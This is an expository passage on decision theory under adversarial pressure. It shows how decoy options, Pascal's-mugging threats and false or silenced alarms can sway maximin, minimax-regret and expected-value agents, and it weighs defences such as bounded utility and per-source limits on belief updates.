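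But the same light can also make this agent take Risky when Safe is better. Suppose the bad state has a probability of 0.8 from the start. Safe yields 1, while Risky averages 0.6, and without a message the regret minimiser takes Safe. After the light, it again thinks the chance of the bad state could be 0 or 1, so its maximum regret is still 1 for Risky and 2 for Safe. It therefore takes Risky and gets 0.4 less on average than it would have with Safe.

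An option's regret also depends on which other options are available. Suppose an adversary advertises a third option that pays 2.5 in the bad state and nothing in the good one. The table shows the regrets after the light.

| Action | Regret if the state is bad | Regret if the state is good | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Risky | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Advertised option | 0 | 3 | 3 |

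The agent switches from Risky to Safe. It never picks the advertised option, so the adversary never has to supply it. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that a maximin agent cannot be made to switch this way, because adding a third action doesn't change how it ranks the other two.

Anderson and Zachary (2022) show in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that this weakness is general. They prove that if an action is the single best one in some scenario, someone can design a decoy that makes a regret minimiser choose that action. They warn that firms could game a planner who uses the rule to choose between their projects. Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret to decide each year which network reinforcements to start. In a constructed example with three projects, whether the planner builds one project depends on whether another is available, even though the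 planner doesn't build the other one.

Anderson and Zachary suggest that comparing each action with the median option, rather than the best, would make extreme decoys less effective. This wouldn't help in the running example, where the median payoff with the decoy present is 1 in both states. Safe always matches the median, while Risky falls short by 1 in the bad state, so the agent still switches to Safe.

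Minimax regret does have one clear advantage over maximin. Suppose an adversary spreads a story about a disaster in which the agent loses 10 if it has taken Safe and 10.1 if it has taken Risky. A maximin agent that treats the story as possible takes Safe because of the 0.1 difference. If the adversary swaps the two numbers, the agent takes Risky, even when the bad state is otherwise 80 percent likely. With two actions, an ambiguous test can push a maximin agent only toward Safe, but a story about a new kind of disaster can push it either way. The regret minimiser ignores both stories because its choice barely changes how much it would lose in the disaster.

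### What the coded light erases

Once the agent's set is {0, 1}, it doesn't show whether the chance of the bad state was 1/2 or 0.8 before the light came on. A rule based only on the set must give the same action in both cases, and that action is wrong in one of them.

An agent can preserve the missing information by putting weights on the codes. If the bad state has a probability of 0.8, the light comes on 80 percent of the time under the plain code, in which "on" means bad, and 20 percent of the time under the reversed code, in which "off" means bad. An agent that starts with equal weights and updates them by Bayes' rule will give a weight of 0.8 to the plain code if the light is on, and to the reversed code if it is off. In both cases, the agent still considers the bad state 80 percent likely.

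| Rule | Choice after the light if the bad state had a 50% chance (Risky is better) | Choice if it had an 80% chance (Safe is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Safe | Safe |
| Hurwicz, α = 1/2 | Risky | Risky |
| Minimax regret | Risky | Risky |
| Smooth, r = 0.5 | Safe | Safe |
| Smooth, r = 0.8 | Risky | Safe |
| Expected value | Risky | Safe |

The regret minimiser would also choose correctly in both cases if it made a plan before the light came on and kept to it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* notes that regret minimisers with several priors, like maximin agents, may want to abandon such plans after updating. An agent that starts with no prior information fares even worse. It learns nothing from prior-by-prior updating if it allows every possible distribution over the states and every state could have produced the data, because its set of distributions stays the same.

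Expected-value maximisation does best in this comparison, although an ordinary Bayesian persuader can still influence it. It has a more serious weakness when an adversary can make claims about very large payoffs.

### Pascal's mugging

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill an enormous number of simulated people. The stranger's claim is almost certainly false, but an expected-value maximiser multiplies the tiny probability that it is true by the number of deaths.

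Yudkowsky was concerned about an AI that assigns lower probabilities to hypotheses that take longer to describe. Each extra bit of description roughly halves the probability, but a few extra symbols can make a number vastly larger. In one notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. The mugger's number, 3^^^^3, has one more arrow. Adding arrows increases the number far faster than it lowers the threat's probability, so the threat dominates the AI's decision.

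In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) replaces the threat with a promise. The mugger offers the victim, Pascal, 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the contents of his wallet, which Pascal values at one happy day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word. By accepting, he would gain 100 happy days in expectation and lose one, so he hands over the wallet.

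An adversary can change an expected-value maximiser's choice by claiming a larger gain or loss, without offering better evidence. In the running example, suppose the agent gives the adversary's story a probability of one in a million. If the story is that Risky will lead to a loss of more than about half a million, the agent takes Safe. If the bad state has a probability of 0.8 and the story is that Risky will bring a gain of more than about 400,000, the agent takes Risky.

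A smooth rule makes threats more effective and promises less so. One example is φ(x) = −e⁻ˣ, which Klibanoff and colleagues show gives the same degree of ambiguity aversion at every level of payoff. Under this rule, if the agent treats the one-in-a-million story as a separate model, a threatened loss of 12 is enough to make it choose Safe. But when the bad state is 80 percent likely, no promise, however large, will make the agent choose Risky unless the agent gives the promise a weight of about a third.

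### Ways to resist the mugger

One remedy is to limit the agent's utility. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of an agent whose utility is capped at 20 billion. A mugger who asks for 20 must then persuade the agent that he has at least a one in a billion chance of delivering. The limit is hard to set, because the mugger can still succeed if it is too high, and the agent stops caring about real gains if it is too low. The limit on losses in Ebtekar and Cohen's agent involves a similar trade-off.

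Another remedy is to assign a claim a lower prior probability the more people it says are affected. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to do this. If a mugger could affect 20 quadrillion people, very few of them could be in a position to decide what happens to the rest, so the victim should think it very unlikely that he is one of those few. If the prior probability of affecting N people is 1/N, the expected number affected is 1 whatever number the mugger names, so he has to produce evidence to make the claim matter more.

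The probability has to fall about as fast as the claim grows. If it falls more slowly, the mugger can always win by naming a larger number. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that if it falls faster, the agent may refuse a single request for $20 but agree to 2,000 requests for a penny with the same total reward. Even at the right rate, this prior would make an agent start out almost certain that humanity can do nothing about global warming, because action on it could affect billions or trillions of future people.

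Dismissing claims of magic doesn't prevent exploitation either. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* asks for a pint of beer and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

A maximin agent is immune to the mugger if its set excludes the mugger's story, because, as Bariletto and colleagues note, methods based on an ambiguity set completely ignore distributions outside it. Cohen and Hutter's agent admits models to its set by weight alone, so in the three-model example it would ignore a story with a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, however large the threat.

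If the story does get into the set, Bostrom's promise still fails, because in the worst case the mugger keeps the wallet and delivers nothing. But Yudkowsky's threat may succeed, like other extortion, if the agent trusts the mugger to keep his word. The mugger doesn't need to name an enormous number, since any loss worse than losing five dollars is enough.

Leaving the story out of the set amounts to giving it zero probability, which an adversary can also exploit. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes someone who ignores any probability of 1/20 or less. A friend offers to roll a twenty-sided die, paying this person a penny on 1 to 19 and taking a ruinous sum from them on a 20. The person ignores the chance of a 20 and accepts. Similarly, an adversary who knows which models a maximin agent leaves out can offer it bets that lose only under those models.

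Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is flawed because it is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory would give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of an enormous gain. A timid theory may pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

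Changing the decision rule mainly changes which kind of manipulation is easy. An adversary can easily manipulate a maximin agent by threatening a disaster it finds plausible, but not by promising vast rewards. An unbounded expected-value maximiser needs good evidence before it responds to a modest threat, but an extravagant threat can sway it with almost no evidence. Adding a decoy option can change a regret minimiser's choice even when it would not affect either of the other two agents.

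### Limiting what one source can do

Designers can combine any of these rules with a limit on how far one source can move the agent's beliefs. Trimming outliers similarly limits the influence of extreme points in training data. Designers can also give the agent protected records that an attacker cannot alter.

A strong prior is the simplest way to limit how much each report changes the agent's beliefs. In one learner that Bariletto and colleagues describe, the prior counts as a fixed number of imaginary observations. Suppose it counts as 10, the agent has 90 real observations, and half of the combined 100 point to the bad state. An attacker would have to add 50 false reports to raise the chance of the bad state to 2/3, the point at which the agent chooses Safe. An honest observer trying to warn the agent of a real danger would also need 50 reports. If one attacker can send all 50, the limit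 has to apply to each source rather than each report.

The next example, an illustration rather than a published result, shows how much payoff an agent loses by limiting each source's influence. Two independent alarms each sound in 80 percent of bad states and never in good ones. An agent that trusts them fully takes Safe if either sounds. A more guarded agent lets each alarm multiply or divide the odds of the bad state by at most 1.5. Starting from even odds, one alarm raises the chance of the bad state to at most 60 percent, which isn't enough for this agent to take Safe, but two alarms raise it to 69 percent, which is enough. The table shows each agent's average payoff.

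| Agent | Both alarms honest | Attacker always sounds one | Attacker always silences one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes Safe if either alarm sounds | 1.98 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| Takes Safe only if both sound | 1.82 | 1.90 | 1.50 |

The limit protects the agent well against false alarms, and the agent loses only 0.16 if nobody attacks. But the limit also makes silencing an alarm more damaging, because the agent will no longer act on the remaining alarm alone. This helps an attacker who wants the agent to take Risky. An attacker who wants it to take Safe could try to get around the limit by setting up a second source, so the agent also needs some way to check that its sources are independent.

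This limit does the most harm when only one source can see the danger. An agent with the limit would ignore a single perfect alarm and give up the 0.5 that trusting it would add. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky describes an extreme version of this problem. A stranger offers to save an unimaginable number of lives for five dollars, then snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. An agent that gave his claim a small enough probability at the start should apparently still be certain that he is lying, even after seeing the silhouette. A limit that the agent can lift after checking a warning for itself would do less harm, as long as the agent has time to check before the danger arrives.
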